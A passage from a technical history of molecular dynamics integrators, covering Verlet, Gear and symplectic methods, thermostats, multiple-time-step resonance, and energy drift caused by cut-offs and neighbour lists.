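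The two chemists also argued that nobody needed the accuracy Gear's method offered at small steps. As in a liquid, only statistical averages matter, because a real protein is never isolated enough to follow a predictable path. They had the impression that energy noise of up to 10% of the natural fluctuation in kinetic energy was acceptable, but admitted that almost nobody had tested integrators with averages in mind.

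For oscillators of a single frequency, we can calculate that the noise in Verlet's energy is (hω)²/4 times the fluctuation in kinetic energy. It reaches the 10% tolerance when hω is about 0.63, or ten steps per vibration. At that step size, the four-value Gear method loses half of an oscillator's energy in about 150 steps.

This is the best support so far for the usual story, because an energy test did count against Gear's method. But the energy error mattered because it limited the time step, and a longer step meant less computation. A user with enough computer time to take sufficiently small steps had no reason to abandon Gear's method.

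Computing time and memory were also prominent among van Gunsteren and Berendsen's reasons for preferring leapfrog in 1990. They ruled out Runge–Kutta methods because these evaluate the force several times per step. They also argued that the higher order of Gear's method gives no benefit when forces are noisy, that Verlet's two-step form has no explicit velocities to rescale for temperature control, and that Beeman's method takes more memory. They called leapfrog one of the most "accurate, stable, and yet simple and efficient" algorithms available, but did not mention symplecticity or long-term drift among their reasons.

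Even the first large comparison of integrators under the name "symplectic" presented them partly as a convenience. In *Symplectic integrators for large scale molecular dynamics simulations*, Gray, Noid and Sumpter (1994) described the methods as extremely simple, with low memory requirements. They tested the integrators first on a small case modelled on Berendsen and van Gunsteren's ideas, then on long runs of a 1,000-unit polyethylene chain, alongside two popular non-symplectic methods, and ranked the methods by efficiency.

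Some of the methods in their survey had a higher order than Verlet's. One fourth-order scheme, by Jeff Candy and Wojciech Rozmus, combines kicks and drifts like those of leapfrog, with three kicks per step of relative size 1.351, −1.702 and 1.351. The negative kick undoes part of the other two so that the largest errors cancel. Each kick or drift is still a shear, so the whole step is symplectic, but each step requires three force evaluations.

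In *Comparison of Very Smooth Cell-Model Trajectories*, Hoover and Hoover (2015) show that higher-order methods gain little in chaotic motion. They followed a single particle bouncing among four fixed repelling ones, with a time step of 0.001. Leapfrog's position stayed within 0.01 of the correct one until time 18, the Candy–Rozmus scheme's until 34 and RK4's until 35. RK4's energy error at that point was only about 10⁻¹³. Small errors roughly double per unit of time in such motion, so a method that starts with errors many thousands of times smaller stays accurate for only about twice as long. They think this is why even the most sophisticated biomolecular simulations still use plain leapfrog.

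In the 1990s, users could still choose between the two families of methods. *Molecular Dynamics*, part of the manual for a commercial program called Discover, describes several forms of Verlet's method and a fourth-order predictor–corrector that needs two energy evaluations per step. Release 95.0 added the velocity form because leapfrog inconveniently gives positions and velocities half a step apart. Leapfrog is now the default integrator in GROMACS's *Molecular dynamics* module. Gear's method remained in use where forces depend on velocities, and the notes *Implementation of Gear's predictor-corrector algorithm* describe it as more convenient in that case than an adapted Verlet method.

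### How thermostats hid heating

One reason the heating of simulated proteins did not settle the matter earlier is that users could quickly correct it without changing the integrator. Berendsen, Postma and colleagues (1984), in *Molecular dynamics with coupling to an external bath*, wrote that rescaling the velocities to correct "thermal drift" had been common practice. When the temperature strayed, the program multiplied every velocity by the same factor to bring it back, usually as seldom as possible to limit the effect on the motion.

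They also wrote that using a cut-off with long-range forces makes slow drifts unavoidable. Their published scheme already used leapfrog, so changing the integrator could not have eliminated this drift.

Their own remedy was a gentler thermostat. At each step the program measures the temperature T, compares it with the target T₀ and multiplies all velocities by

λ = √[1 + (h/τ)(T₀/T − 1)]

This thermostat pulls the temperature towards the target at the rate (T₀ − T)/τ, where the user chooses the time τ. Suppose that errors of any kind heat the system at a steady rate R. The temperature then settles at Rτ above the target, where the thermostat removes heat as fast as the errors supply it. With R = 1 kelvin per picosecond and τ = 0.1 picoseconds, the temperature is 0.1 kelvin too high. Without the thermostat, it would rise by 100 kelvin in 100 picoseconds. A user who looks only at the temperature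 would miss this drift, and has to add up the heat that the thermostat removes to find it.

The thermostat removes the heat but not the error that produced it. Errors may heat some motions faster than others, but a single thermostat scales all velocities alike. It therefore cools the unaffected motions too, and heat has to flow to them from the affected ones. The average temperature is then right, but parts of the system are too hot or too cold. Rescaling also changes how the total energy fluctuates, so the Lebowitz–Percus–Verlet formula for specific heat, which assumes constant energy, no longer applies.

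The damage is not always large. Berendsen and colleagues cite a test by Schneider and Stoll on 3,200 coupled oscillators, in which rescaling the velocities at every step barely changed the frequencies and damping of the motion.

A thermostat can also introduce an error while appearing to correct one. In *Equipartition and the Calculation of Temperature in Biomolecular Simulations* (2010), Eastwood, Stafford and colleagues simulated the protein ubiquitin in water at constant energy, using velocity Verlet with a 2 fs step. The energy hardly drifted, yet the protein appeared to be about 6 kelvin colder than the water around it, which should be impossible at equilibrium.

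They traced the difference to the way programs calculate temperature. The usual formula squares the integrator's momentum. But Verlet's points follow the modified Hamiltonian, for which velocity is no longer exactly momentum divided by mass. The correct formula averages momentum times velocity, with the velocity estimated from several successive positions. For an oscillator, the usual formula gives a temperature that is too low by a fraction of about (hω)²/6. At hω = 0.5, a vibration at 300 kelvin appears to be at 287. Squaring the more accurate velocity instead makes the temperature too high by a similar amount. When temperature was calculated from momentum times velocity, protein and water had the same temperature.

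Many users had treated such readings as a real fault and given the protein and the water separate thermostats. Eastwood and colleagues found that at large but widely used time steps, the two thermostats make the false readings agree, which forces the true temperatures apart. One thermostat then keeps supplying heat and the other keeps removing it, so heat flows continuously through the simulated system.

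### When the theory arrived

Mathematicians could have explained why Verlet's method behaves well before he published it. Skeel and Cieśliński (2020), in *On the famous unpublished preprint*, describe how René De Vogelaere came to work out the explanation. At a meeting on 14 April 1956 about a particle accelerator planned for the American Midwest, the physicist James Snyder described the problem of following protons over very long times. De Vogelaere, a Belgian mathematician at Notre Dame University in Indiana, finished his report a week later.

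De Vogelaere suspected that the worst effect of numerical errors was to destroy the geometric property now called symplecticity, so he looked for methods that would preserve it. He reasoned that if the computed motion had the same character as the true motion, the errors of the method might do no more harm than the errors of the physical model. He proved that two known first-order methods are symplectic, combined them into the second-order leapfrog method, and extended this work to systems whose energy does not split into a kinetic and a potential part. He expected that second-order methods might give meaningful results even with steps that were not very small.

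Skeel and Cieśliński find no further work on the subject until 1983. That year Ronald Ruth, who also worked on accelerators and did not know of the preprint, proved again that leapfrog is symplectic and derived a third-order method. Later that year Paul Channell, also working independently, wrote an internal report on the subject at Los Alamos. Feng Kang presented his own discovery in Beijing in 1984, but he published it in a young journal and it initially drew little attention. Ge Zhong and Jerrold Marsden credited De Vogelaere, Channell and Feng in 1988. A talk by Jesús María Sanz-Serna in 1989 brought the idea to a wider group of numerical analysts.

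The theory reached most specialists three years after the protein test that favoured Verlet's method, so it can have had little or no influence on that test. Most of the molecular dynamics papers that used it appeared in the 1990s. Toxvaerd applied the modified Hamiltonian to a simulated liquid in 1994, the same year as Gray, Noid and Sumpter's comparison, and in 1997 Robert Skeel, Guihua Zhang and Tamar Schlick analysed a family of symplectic integrators for molecular use. Others used the theory to build methods with several time steps.

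Toxvaerd and colleagues later tested the modified Hamiltonian directly by simulating 2,000 Lennard-Jones atoms with leapfrog and adding the first correction term to the energy. The correction reduced the fluctuations by a factor of 100, to less than a millionth of the energy. Most of the apparent error in Verlet's energy therefore comes from measuring a quantity slightly different from the one the method conserves.

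By 1995 chemists had a predictor–corrector method that was symplectic and time-reversible and still needed only one force evaluation per step. In tests on two small systems, it conserved energy much better than velocity Verlet for the same amount of computation.

### Whether symplecticity is the cause

Verlet's method is symplectic and time-reversible, and it also preserves volume in phase space, which is a weaker condition than symplecticity when there is more than one coordinate. We need a method with only some of these properties to find out which of them keeps the energy steady.

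Hairer, McLachlan and Skeel (2008), in *On Energy Conservation of the Simplified Takahashi–Imada Method*, studied such a case. The method they tested is Verlet's with a single change. Wherever Verlet's method uses the force f(x), this one uses

g(x) = f(x + h²f(x)/12)

which is the force at a slightly displaced position. The change costs a second force evaluation per step and cancels much of Verlet's error. The method is still time-reversible, and its kicks and drifts are still shears, so it preserves volume. But a kick is symplectic only if the matrix of derivatives of the force is symmetric, as it is for any force that derives from a potential energy. With two or more coordinates, g generally fails this condition.

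Their theory predicts that the largest energy drift term vanishes if the potential is a polynomial of degree four or less. Otherwise the energy can drift steadily, at a rate proportional to h⁴. In chaotic motion, the theory predicts that energy gains and losses usually cancel on average, so the typical error grows with the square root of time, as in a random walk.

The experiments showed all three. On the Hénon–Heiles model, whose potential is cubic, they saw no energy drift in ten million steps, or two million units of time. They then replaced the cubic term in one coordinate with a fifth-power term and started 100 runs from slightly different points. In 98 of them the energy wandered randomly. In the other two it rose or fell steadily for long stretches, one of which lasted 947,415 steps.

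The third experiment, which comes closest to molecular dynamics, used nine particles in a plane with Lennard-Jones forces and a step of 0.2. After 20,000 units of time, the random walk in the energy had reached a typical size of 3 × 10⁻⁶, completely hidden by the ordinary fluctuation of about 10⁻³. At the same rate, the walk would take about ten billion steps to grow as large as the fluctuation. The test shows that a non-symplectic method can drift, but a chemist who used this one for a small chaotic system would probably never notice the drift.

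In their simplest example, which has only one coordinate, the modified method is symplectic, yet the energy still drifted when a lopsided pendulum kept turning in the same direction. At h = 0.2, the energy fell steadily, by about 0.01 over 10,000 steps. The altered force g explains this drift too. Over one full turn the true force does no net work, but g does a little, so its potential energy is slightly lower after each turn. There is therefore no single-valued modified Hamiltonian to prevent the drift. Hairer and colleagues conclude that symplecticity alone is not sufficient to prevent drift. The modified Hamiltonian must also be defined consistently everywhere the motion goes, and the motion must stay within a bounded region.

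Strict symplecticity is not necessary for bounded energy error either. Rahman's repeated corrections lead to the trapezoidal rule, which is not symplectic. But a small change of variables turns it into the implicit midpoint rule, which is symplectic, so the trapezoidal rule's energy error stays bounded in the same way. In all these cases the method nearly conserves a function close to the true energy, and symplecticity is the most dependable way to ensure this.

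Some molecular dynamicists have emphasized time reversibility instead. In a 1993 paper, Levesque and Verlet carried out the two-step rule in integer arithmetic, which removes round-off error, so that a reversed run retraces its path exactly. Toxvaerd and colleagues introduce energy conservation as an observed property of time-reversible discrete dynamics, but then explain it with the modified Hamiltonian. The notes *Verlet Integration* go further and state that reversal symmetry and momentum conservation together imply that energy does not drift.

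The pendulum shows that reversibility alone does not prevent drift, since the method is time-reversible and still drifts. In integer arithmetic, it would also retrace its path exactly, because the two-step rule is reversible for any force that depends only on position, including one that steadily adds energy.

But reversibility does help in a liquid. If a reversible method gains a little energy along some stretch of motion, it loses the same amount when that stretch is run backwards. Chaotic motion normally passes through a stretch and its reverse equally often, so the gains and losses cancel on average and only the random walk remains. The pendulum never turns back, so its losses add up. For regular motion, if the frequencies meet certain conditions and the steps are small enough, reversible methods conserve energy over exponentially long times, as symplectic ones do, and their position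 errors grow only in proportion to time.

Reversing a run is also a poor check on its accuracy. In Hoover and Hoover's test, a leapfrog run reversed at any time up to 47 returned to within 0.01 of its starting point, even though its position had been off by more than 0.01 since time 18.

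## Multiple time steps in molecular dynamics: drift, then resonance

A protein simulation spends most of its computing time on the many pairs of atoms that are far apart, even though the forces between them change slowly. The forces in chemical bonds take little time to compute but change so fast that they limit the time step for all the other forces. Multiple time stepping computes the slow forces only once per outer step, of length T, and the fast forces at each of n inner steps, of length h = T/n.

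To estimate the possible saving, suppose that a tenth of all pairs are close enough to count as fast and that n is 8. For every 100 pairs, eight ordinary steps take 800 pair calculations, whereas one outer step takes 80 fast ones and 90 slow ones, 4.7 times fewer in total. The saving rises towards a factor of n as the forces reach further, because the number of pairs grows with the cube of the cut-off distance, as Tuckerman, Berne and Martyna (1991) point out in *Molecular dynamics algorithm for multiple time scales*.

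Protein researchers badly needed such a saving in computing time around 1990. In *Generalized Verlet Algorithm for Efficient Molecular Dynamics Simulations with Long-Range Interactions*, Grubmuller, Heller and colleagues (1991) estimated that simulating one nanosecond of a 12,600-atom molecule's motion would take several weeks on the fastest computers. Ignoring interactions between distant atoms would have been faster, but they thought it could make the molecule rearrange artificially.

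### Holding the slow force

William Streett, Dominic Tildesley and Graham Saville published a multiple-time-step method for liquids in 1978. Between updates, their program estimated the slowly varying forces from their time derivatives. It ran three to eight times faster than a conventional program and needed only a little more memory.

Many protein programs adopted a simpler scheme, the twin-range method. The program computes the forces from more distant neighbours only every 10 to 20 femtoseconds (fs) and holds them constant in between (Pechlaner, Oostenbrink and van Gunsteren, *On the use of multiple-time-step algorithms to save computing effort*, 2021).

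A held force is always out of date, on average by T/2. We can calculate the effect by adding a second, weaker spring to the oscillator from the first section. Let the fast spring give an acceleration of −ω²x and the slow one −εx, with ε much smaller than ω². Delaying the slow acceleration by T/2 changes it to roughly −εx + ½εTv. The extra term pushes the weight in the direction in which it is already moving, so the energy grows at the rate εT/2. If the slow force is repulsive, ε is negative and the energy falls instead. When the inner steps follow the fast motion exactly, each outer step multiplies the energy, on average, by

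1 + (ε/ω²)(1 − cos ωT)

For an attractive slow force this is above 1 at almost every T, so a shorter outer step slows the heating without stopping it.

Tuckerman, Berne and Rossi (1991), in *Molecular dynamics algorithm*, measured energy drift in TJ, an early multiple-time-step method. They tested it on a fluid whose fast motion was ten times faster than its slow motion. The energy drifted systematically, and TJ needed velocity rescaling to keep going. It conserved energy about a thousand times less well than velocity Verlet or their own method, the reference system propagator algorithm (RESPA).

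In the version of RESPA for long-range forces, the program takes n inner steps with the fast forces and the held slow force. It then computes the new slow force and corrects the velocities by ½T times the change in the slow acceleration. On the two-spring oscillator, this correction cancels most of the heating. The energy still grows by a fraction

(ε/ω²)(1 − cos ωT − ½ωT sin ωT)

per outer step, or about εω²T⁴/24 when T is small. The old slow force has guided the positions throughout the step, and correcting the velocities at the end doesn't undo that. The step is therefore not time-reversible.

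Tuckerman, Berne and Martyna tested this version on 864 atoms, the same number Rahman and Verlet had used. At equal energy conservation, it ran 2.4 to 3.5 times faster than velocity Verlet for ordinary Lennard-Jones forces and up to 4.8 times faster for longer-range forces. But their runs lasted only 300 inner steps, too few to reveal a slow drift. *Molecular dynamics with multiple time scales* (Tuckerman and Berne, 1991) combined this division by distance with a division by mass. In a mixture of 40 light atoms and 824 atoms a hundred times heavier, some motions are slow because the atoms are heavy and others because the forces are weak. Using both divisions made simulations of this mixture up to 20 times faster.

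### Applying the slow force as a kick

Grubmuller and colleagues knew that holding the slow forces spoils energy conservation, and they looked for a replacement. They required that if every pair happened to be in the slow class, the method should reduce to Verlet's with time step T. With the further condition that no force may act backwards, this leaves only one possibility. The program has to apply the whole slow force at a single moment, n times as strong, and leave it out of the other inner steps. They called the result Verlet-I. In terms of kicks and drifts, one outer step goes as follows:

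1. Change every velocity by ½T times the slow acceleration.
2. Take n velocity Verlet steps of length h, using the fast forces alone.
3. Compute the slow forces at the new positions and again change every velocity by ½T times the slow acceleration.

The slow forces from the third move are reused in the first move of the next step, so an outer step needs one slow force evaluation and n fast ones. Like Verlet's, the method is symplectic and time-reversible, provided the fast and slow forces each derive from a potential energy.

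In 1992 Tuckerman, Berne and Martyna published the same method as a reversible form of RESPA, or r-RESPA. It is also known as the impulse method. On the two-spring oscillator, it eliminates the drift for most values of T.

Concern about energy mattered more here than in Verlet's choice in 1967. Grubmuller and colleagues wanted their method to match Verlet's because this "ascertains energy conservation". But they were trying to improve a scheme meant only for speed, and they did not stay with the symplectic version they had found.

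They reasoned from a thought experiment with three charges. A positive atom A and a negative atom B orbit each other closely, far from a third charge, C. C pulls A and B in opposite directions, and Verlet-I applies these pulls as occasional strong kicks. If the interval between kicks is close to the pair's orbital period, the kicks can build up an "artificial resonance". They considered gravity less dangerous because C would pull A and B in the same direction, but resonances with the time step also affect integrators for planets.

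They concluded that Verlet-I could handle only three or four distance classes. Each class is updated half as often as the next one in, so with four classes the slow kick comes every eight inner steps, or every 2 fs at their inner step of 0.25 fs.

They preferred a second method, Verlet-II, which spreads the slow force over all the inner steps by extrapolating from its last two values. This allowed eight classes, with the outermost updated only every 128 steps, or 32 fs, and it cut the computing time for a protein of 12,637 atoms by a factor of seven. But like Gear's method, Verlet-II uses forces from earlier steps, so it is one-sided in time. It also stores two forces per atom for every class, which halves the size of the largest molecule that fits in memory.

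How a program divides the forces also affects energy conservation. If the boundary between distance classes is sharp, a pair's force jumps from one class to the other when the pair crosses it. The modified Hamiltonian argument then does not apply, because it requires smooth forces. Tuckerman, Berne and Martyna replaced the boundary with a switching function, which shifts the force gradually from the fast part to the slow part over a short range of distances without changing the total force. In one liquid, this allowed six inner steps per outer step instead of three, with the same energy conservation.

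Getting the division right remained difficult for many years. Stuart, Zhou and Berne (1996), in *Molecular dynamics with multiple time scales*, proposed rules for it, including dividing a system by particle only when the masses differ greatly. Morrone, Zhou and Berne (2010), in *Molecular Dynamics with Multiple Time Scales*, found that multiple time stepping was by then widely used, but that some implementations still drifted because of how they divided the forces between unbonded atoms.

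### Resonance at half a vibration

The two-spring oscillator also shows when Grubmuller and colleagues' resonance occurs. If the inner steps follow the fast motion exactly, they multiply the pair (x, v) by the matrix R, and each half of the slow kick multiplies it by K:

R has the rows (cos ωT, (1/ω) sin ωT) and (−ω sin ωT, cos ωT)

K has the rows (1, 0) and (−εT/2, 1)

One outer step is M = KRK. Its determinant is 1, as it must be for a symplectic step, and its trace (the sum of the two diagonal entries) is

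2 cos ωT − (εT/ω) sin ωT

Because the determinant of M is 1, its eigenvalues are λ and 1/λ. Their sum is the trace. As long as the trace lies between −2 and 2, both eigenvalues have size 1 and the motion stays bounded. Outside that range, one eigenvalue is larger than 1 in size, and the motion grows by that factor at every step.

At ωT = π the trace is exactly −2. Just below π the sine is small but positive, so the second term lowers the trace below −2. If we write ωT as π − η, the motion is unstable when tan(η/2) is less than εT/2ω. The unstable range therefore extends from about ωT = π(1 − ε/ω²) up to π. In the middle of this range, the energy grows by a factor of about e^(πε/ω²) per outer step. For a repulsive slow force, the range lies just above π instead.

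For a bond that vibrates once every 10 fs and a slow spring one hundredth as stiff, outer steps between about 4.95 and 5.00 fs are unstable. In the middle of that range, the energy grows by 3.2% per outer step and doubles in about 0.11 ps.

This happens for the same reason that well-timed pushes make a swing go higher. The slow kick always points towards the centre, so it speeds up the weight if the weight is moving inwards. Half a period later the weight is on the other side, again moving inwards, and the next kick speeds it up too. At other intervals the weight is moving outwards about as often as inwards when the kicks arrive, so their effects cancel.

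A symplectic method can behave this way because preserving area does not keep points close together. M stretches a patch of the phase plane in one direction and shrinks it by the same factor in another. It even has an exactly conserved quantity,

v² + (ω² + εTω cot ωT − ¼ε²T²)x²

When T is small, the factor multiplying x² is positive and the computed points stay on an ellipse, as they do with Verlet's method. In the unstable range, the factor is negative and the points lie on a hyperbola, so they can move arbitrarily far away while the conserved quantity stays constant.

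The table gives each method's average energy growth per outer step on this oscillator, again with ε = 0.01ω² and a 10 fs vibration.

| ωT | T | Slow force held | RESPA (1991) | r-RESPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 fs | 0.12% | 0.003% | no growth |
| 1 | 1.59 fs | 0.46% | 0.04% | no growth |
| 2 | 3.18 fs | 1.4% | 0.5% | no growth |
| 3.126 | 4.98 fs | 2.0% | 5.8% | 3.2% |

The symplectic method removes the drift seen at every outer step size in the table, but it can still fail abruptly at particular sizes. In 1993 Jeffrey Biesiadecki and Robert Skeel warned of both problems in *Dangers of multiple time step methods*: nonsymplectic methods can be unstable or dissipative, and symplectic methods can produce artificial resonance.

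### The limit in femtoseconds

The fastest bonds in a protein vibrate about once every 10 fs, so the first resonance comes at an outer step of about 5 fs. Skeel and Izaguirre named their paper *The Five Femtosecond Time Step Barrier* after this limit. They explained the instability with a similar linear model and observed that it is less pronounced at a still longer outer step. The oscillator is likewise stable again above ωT = π, until the next unstable range just below 2π. This stable range is of little use for a protein, which has vibrations of many frequencies, because a step safely past half the period of one bond may be close to half the period of another.

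The slow forces in a real molecule are also nonlinear, which makes the limit stricter. Ma, Izaguirre and Skeel found in *Verlet-I/r-RESPA/Impulse is limited by nonlinear instabilities* (2003) that constant-energy simulations become unstable when the outer step is a third of the fastest period, and possibly when it is a quarter. For a 10 fs vibration, those steps are 3.3 and 2.5 fs. Their simulations of a water droplet and a protein with flexible bonds, and of a protein in water with constraints, matched the predictions of a nonlinear model.

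These fractions come from the energy that each kick adds, which is proportional to the velocity times the slow force. If the slow force is proportional to x, this product repeats every half period, so the energy contributions from kicks at that interval add up, while those from kicks every third of a period cancel. If the slow force also has a term in x², the product has a part that repeats every third of a period, so contributions at that interval add up too. A term in x³ has the same effect for kicks every quarter of a period.

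Under the stricter limits, r-RESPA has little advantage over fixing the bond lengths. A program that fixes all bond lengths can take single steps of 2 fs, as van Gunsteren and Berendsen recommended in 1990. One that uses r-RESPA and lets the bonds vibrate can go at most 2.5 to 3.3 fs between updates of the slow forces.

Pechlaner and colleagues tested outer steps on both sides of the limit by simulating 1,000 flexible water molecules for 20 picoseconds without a thermostat. The inner step, used for the forces within each molecule, was 1 fs. With an outer step of 3 fs, the temperature was 313 kelvin for the molecules' motion from place to place and 310 for their rotation and vibration. With an outer step of 5 fs, these temperatures were 208 and 627 kelvin. The slow kicks had heated the vibrations, while the molecules as a whole moved too slowly.

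The run at 3 fs was less sound than its temperatures suggest, because the energy stored in the stretching and bending of the molecules was 26% lower than in a run that updated all forces every 1 fs. This may be because the steady pull of a neighbouring molecule was applied in kicks. At the moment of each kick, a bond is stretched less than it would be under a continuous pull, by about 30% for a 10 fs vibration kicked every 3 fs.

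Total energy would have been a poor warning. It rose by about 0.14 kilojoules per mole of water per picosecond in the 3 fs run, but it rose just as fast in a run that updated all forces every 0.1 fs. The time step was therefore not the main cause, and truncating the forces at a cut-off is a more likely one. The rise became clearly steeper only at 5 fs, at about 0.59 in the same units.

### Averaging, damping and heavier hydrogens

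Skeel and Izaguirre proposed the mollified impulse method, which evaluates the slow potential energy at time-averaged positions. Averaging largely removes the bond vibrations, so the slow kicks no longer respond to them. The program then differentiates the slow potential energy with respect to the actual positions, so the slow force still derives from a potential and the method remains symplectic.

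If the oscillator's weight starts from rest at x and its fast motion is averaged from T before the kick to T after it, the averaged position is x sin(ωT)/ωT. The slow spring's stiffness is then multiplied by the square of sin(ωT)/ωT. One factor comes from evaluating the force at the averaged position, and the other from the slope of that position as a function of x. Both factors are zero at ωT = π, so the kick vanishes where it would otherwise do harm.

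Averaging requires extra computation and deliberately makes the slow force wrong for fast vibrations, and the gain is moderate. *Overcoming instabilities in Verlet-I/r-RESPA with the mollified impulse method* (Izaguirre, Qun and colleagues, 2002) reports that, for a given amount of drift, averaging allows an outer step 50% longer than r-RESPA's.

Damping allows longer steps because it removes the energy that the resonance supplies. Langevin dynamics applies friction and random kicks to every atom, balanced to hold the chosen temperature. Ma and colleagues combined mild damping with averaged forces and reached outer steps three to four times as long as r-RESPA's, "while still retaining some accuracy".

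The friction needed depends on how fast the resonance grows. To stop the 3.2% growth in the earlier example, friction would have to damp velocities at a rate of about 6 per picosecond, so that an atom's velocity lost its correlation with earlier values in about 0.16 picoseconds. Averages over positions can stay accurate, but the friction changes diffusion and other measures of how fast things happen. Total energy is also no longer constant, so the user can't use it to check the integrator. *Stochastic, resonance-free multiple time-step algorithm for molecular dynamics* (2013) continued the search for larger steps by this route, and its full title includes the phrase "very large time steps".

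A third remedy changes the masses of the atoms rather than the integrator. The fastest vibrations involve hydrogen because it is light. If a program moves two units of mass from a carbon atom to the hydrogen bonded to it, the hydrogen weighs 3 units and the carbon 10. The frequency of the bond depends on m₁m₂/(m₁ + m₂), which rises from 0.92 to 2.31, so the period lengthens by 58%. A 10 fs vibration then takes about 16 fs, and the first resonance moves from 5 to 8 fs. In classical mechanics the masses do not affect averages that depend only on positions, so the protein's equilibrium structure stays correct, but its rates of motion become inaccurate because the hydrogens respond too slowly.

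Fixing the bond lengths avoids the bond resonances altogether, since nothing is left to vibrate at those frequencies. Pechlaner and colleagues compared this approach with multiple time stepping on a small protein in a vacuum, over 100 picoseconds. At comparable cost, fixed bonds conserved energy better and distorted other properties less:

| Bonds | Inner step | Outer step | Energy noise, relative to kinetic energy fluctuation |
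|---|---|---|---|
| fixed | none | 2 fs | 7% |
| vibrating, slow kicks | 0.5 fs | 1.5 fs | 23% |
| vibrating, slow kicks | 0.5 fs | 2.5 fs | 41% |
| vibrating, slow kicks | 1 fs | 3 fs | 48% |
| vibrating, slow kicks | 1 fs | 5 fs | unstable |

Only the fixed bonds meet the 10% tolerance that van Gunsteren and Berendsen had suggested. The runs with slow kicks that completed the 100 picoseconds showed no noticeable lasting drift, as expected of a symplectic method outside its unstable ranges. All the runs that held the slow forces constant between updates were unstable.

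Pechlaner and colleagues still expect held forces to work well for distant neighbours, whose forces do change slowly, and they advise against kicks there if strong opposing forces act between the separated parts. Grubmuller and colleagues raised a similar objection thirty years earlier.

They also give a physical reason to prefer fixed bonds. At ordinary temperatures a real bond is usually in its lowest quantum state, which a rigid rod represents better than a classical spring does. But fixed bonds are harder to divide among many processors because correcting one bond disturbs the next, a problem that kicks don't have.

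By 2021, fixing bond lengths had long been standard practice in biomolecular simulation, but using separate time steps for bond forces was not standard. Multiple time stepping is still available. The manual page *run_style command* for LAMMPS, a widely used simulation program, explains how to choose the number of r-RESPA levels, the number of inner steps between them and the level at which to compute each kind of force. *Multiple Time Scales Method (MTS)*, from the documentation of the protein program CHARMM, covers r-RESPA for Newtonian motion and LN, a damped alternative that two developers added in 1997 and 1998.

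## Heating caused by the forces: cut-offs and machine-learned models

The steady rise of energy in Pechlaner and colleagues' simulated water probably came from the forces, and a better integrator cannot stop such heating. Verlet's method is guaranteed to keep the energy steady only if every force is minus the slope of a single smooth function U of the positions. Programs break this requirement in small ways to run faster, and some machine-learned models of the forces are built without it.

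### A force with a swirl

Take a particle of mass 1 on a spring in a plane, with the force −ω²(x, y), and add a swirl of strength c:

c(−y, x)

At distance r from the centre, the added force has size cr and points anticlockwise along the circle. One anticlockwise circuit covers a distance 2πr, so the swirl does work

cr × 2πr = 2πcr²

The particle is then back where it started, so any function of position has its original value. The work therefore appears as extra kinetic energy, and no potential energy U can account for it. A particle that goes around the circuit clockwise loses the same amount.

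This heating occurs even when the equations of motion are solved exactly. A particle on a circle of radius r has energy ω²r². For small c, its energy grows as e^(ct/ω) if it moves anticlockwise and shrinks as e^(−ct/ω) if it moves clockwise. With ω = 1 and c = 0.01, an anticlockwise particle gains 6.5% in energy per circuit, and Verlet's method with a step of h = 0.5 gives 6.6%. Shortening the step brings the computed gain closer to the exact value but does not remove the heating.

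If a particle starts by swinging in a straight line through the centre, its motion is an equal mixture of the two circular motions. Its energy follows ½(e^(ct/ω) + e^(−ct/ω)), which rises from the start because the gains compound while the losses shrink. This kind of error can therefore heat a system even if neither direction of rotation dominates at first.

Under this force, Verlet's method still preserves phase-space volume and is still time-reversible. It is no longer symplectic, because the matrix of derivatives of the force, with rows (−ω², −c) and (c, −ω²), is not symmetric.

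### Cut-offs

If the force between two atoms depends only on their distance and drops to zero at a cut-off, it is still the slope of an energy function, the original one shifted to reach zero there. The cut-off alone therefore does not make the force non-conservative. But a program that reports the unshifted energy will show false jumps. At Rahman's cut-off of 2.25σ the Lennard-Jones energy is −0.031ε, so the reported total changes by that amount whenever a pair crosses the cut-off, even though the atoms' kinetic energy does not jump.

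The shifted energy has a kink at the cut-off, where the force jumps from F to zero, and this causes a real error. Verlet's method applies the force in kicks, each covering one time step h. A pair that separates past the cut-off at speed v between two kicks therefore feels the force for up to half a step too long or too short, which gives an energy error between −Fvh/2 and +Fvh/2. For a typical pair in Rahman's argon, the error is at most about 0.0002ε, less than a hundredth of the false jump. Successive errors vary in sign and largely cancel.

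Cutting off whole molecules is more harmful than cutting off individual atoms. Older programs often included either all the forces between two molecules or none, depending on the distance between their centres. Two water molecules may drift apart across the cut-off while aligned to attract, turn freely while out of range, and return aligned to repel. The forces inside the cut-off then turn them back towards the attractive alignment, which adds kinetic energy, and the loop can repeat. For molecules 0.9 nanometres apart with a dipole moment of 2.35 debye, as in a common water model, the potential energy of the pair ranges from about −0.9 to +0.9 kilojoules per mole. One loop can therefore add up to 1.8 kilojoules per mole, nearly three quarters of kT at room temperature. Molecules within range tend to settle into attractive alignments, so they leave with low potential energy more often than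 they return with it, and the liquid heats steadily.

According to the *Molecular Dynamics* chapter of the GROMACS manual, exact atom-by-atom cut-offs have replaced these groups. By default, GROMACS also shifts each pair's energy to zero at the cut-off. The manual describes the remaining drift as extremely small and often unnoticeable. Users who want to remove it can make the forces fade smoothly to zero.

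### Outdated neighbour lists

Keeping Verlet's neighbour list too long introduces another error, because the program ignores the forces between unlisted pairs that have come within the cut-off. The computed force then depends on where the atoms were when the list was built as well as where they are now, so it cannot be the gradient of any function of their present positions alone.

GROMACS lets the user set a tolerance for this error, expressed as energy drift. The program rebuilds its pair list at fixed intervals. To choose the list's margin beyond the cut-off, it treats each atom of mass m as moving freely at a random thermal speed, so the atom's typical displacement along any direction after time t is t√(kT/m). For a list that lasts 18 fs at 300 kelvin, this is 0.028 nanometres for hydrogen and 0.007 for oxygen. The program uses these displacements and the shape of the energy near the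 cut-off to estimate the average error from missed pairs. It then searches for the margin that reduces the error to the tolerance.

The default tolerance is 0.005 kilojoules per mole per nanosecond for each particle. If all of that energy became kinetic energy of freely moving atoms, they would warm by about 0.4 kelvin per nanosecond. The manual reports that the real drift is usually ten times smaller, partly because hydrogen atoms vibrate within their molecules rather than moving freely.

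In the test on water, the drift was also small with no margin, because two errors nearly cancelled. Missed pairs of hydrogens raised the energy, while missed pairs of hydrogen and oxygen lowered it. The program avoids counting on such cancellation in its estimate by averaging the absolute values of the errors.

### Round-off, and drift as a measure of accuracy

Single-precision arithmetic, which stores about seven digits, is faster than double precision but introduces more round-off error. In GROMACS, rounding errors from holding bond lengths fixed cause an energy drift of around 0.0001 kilojoules per mole per nanosecond for each particle, so setting the neighbour-list tolerance far below this would gain nothing.

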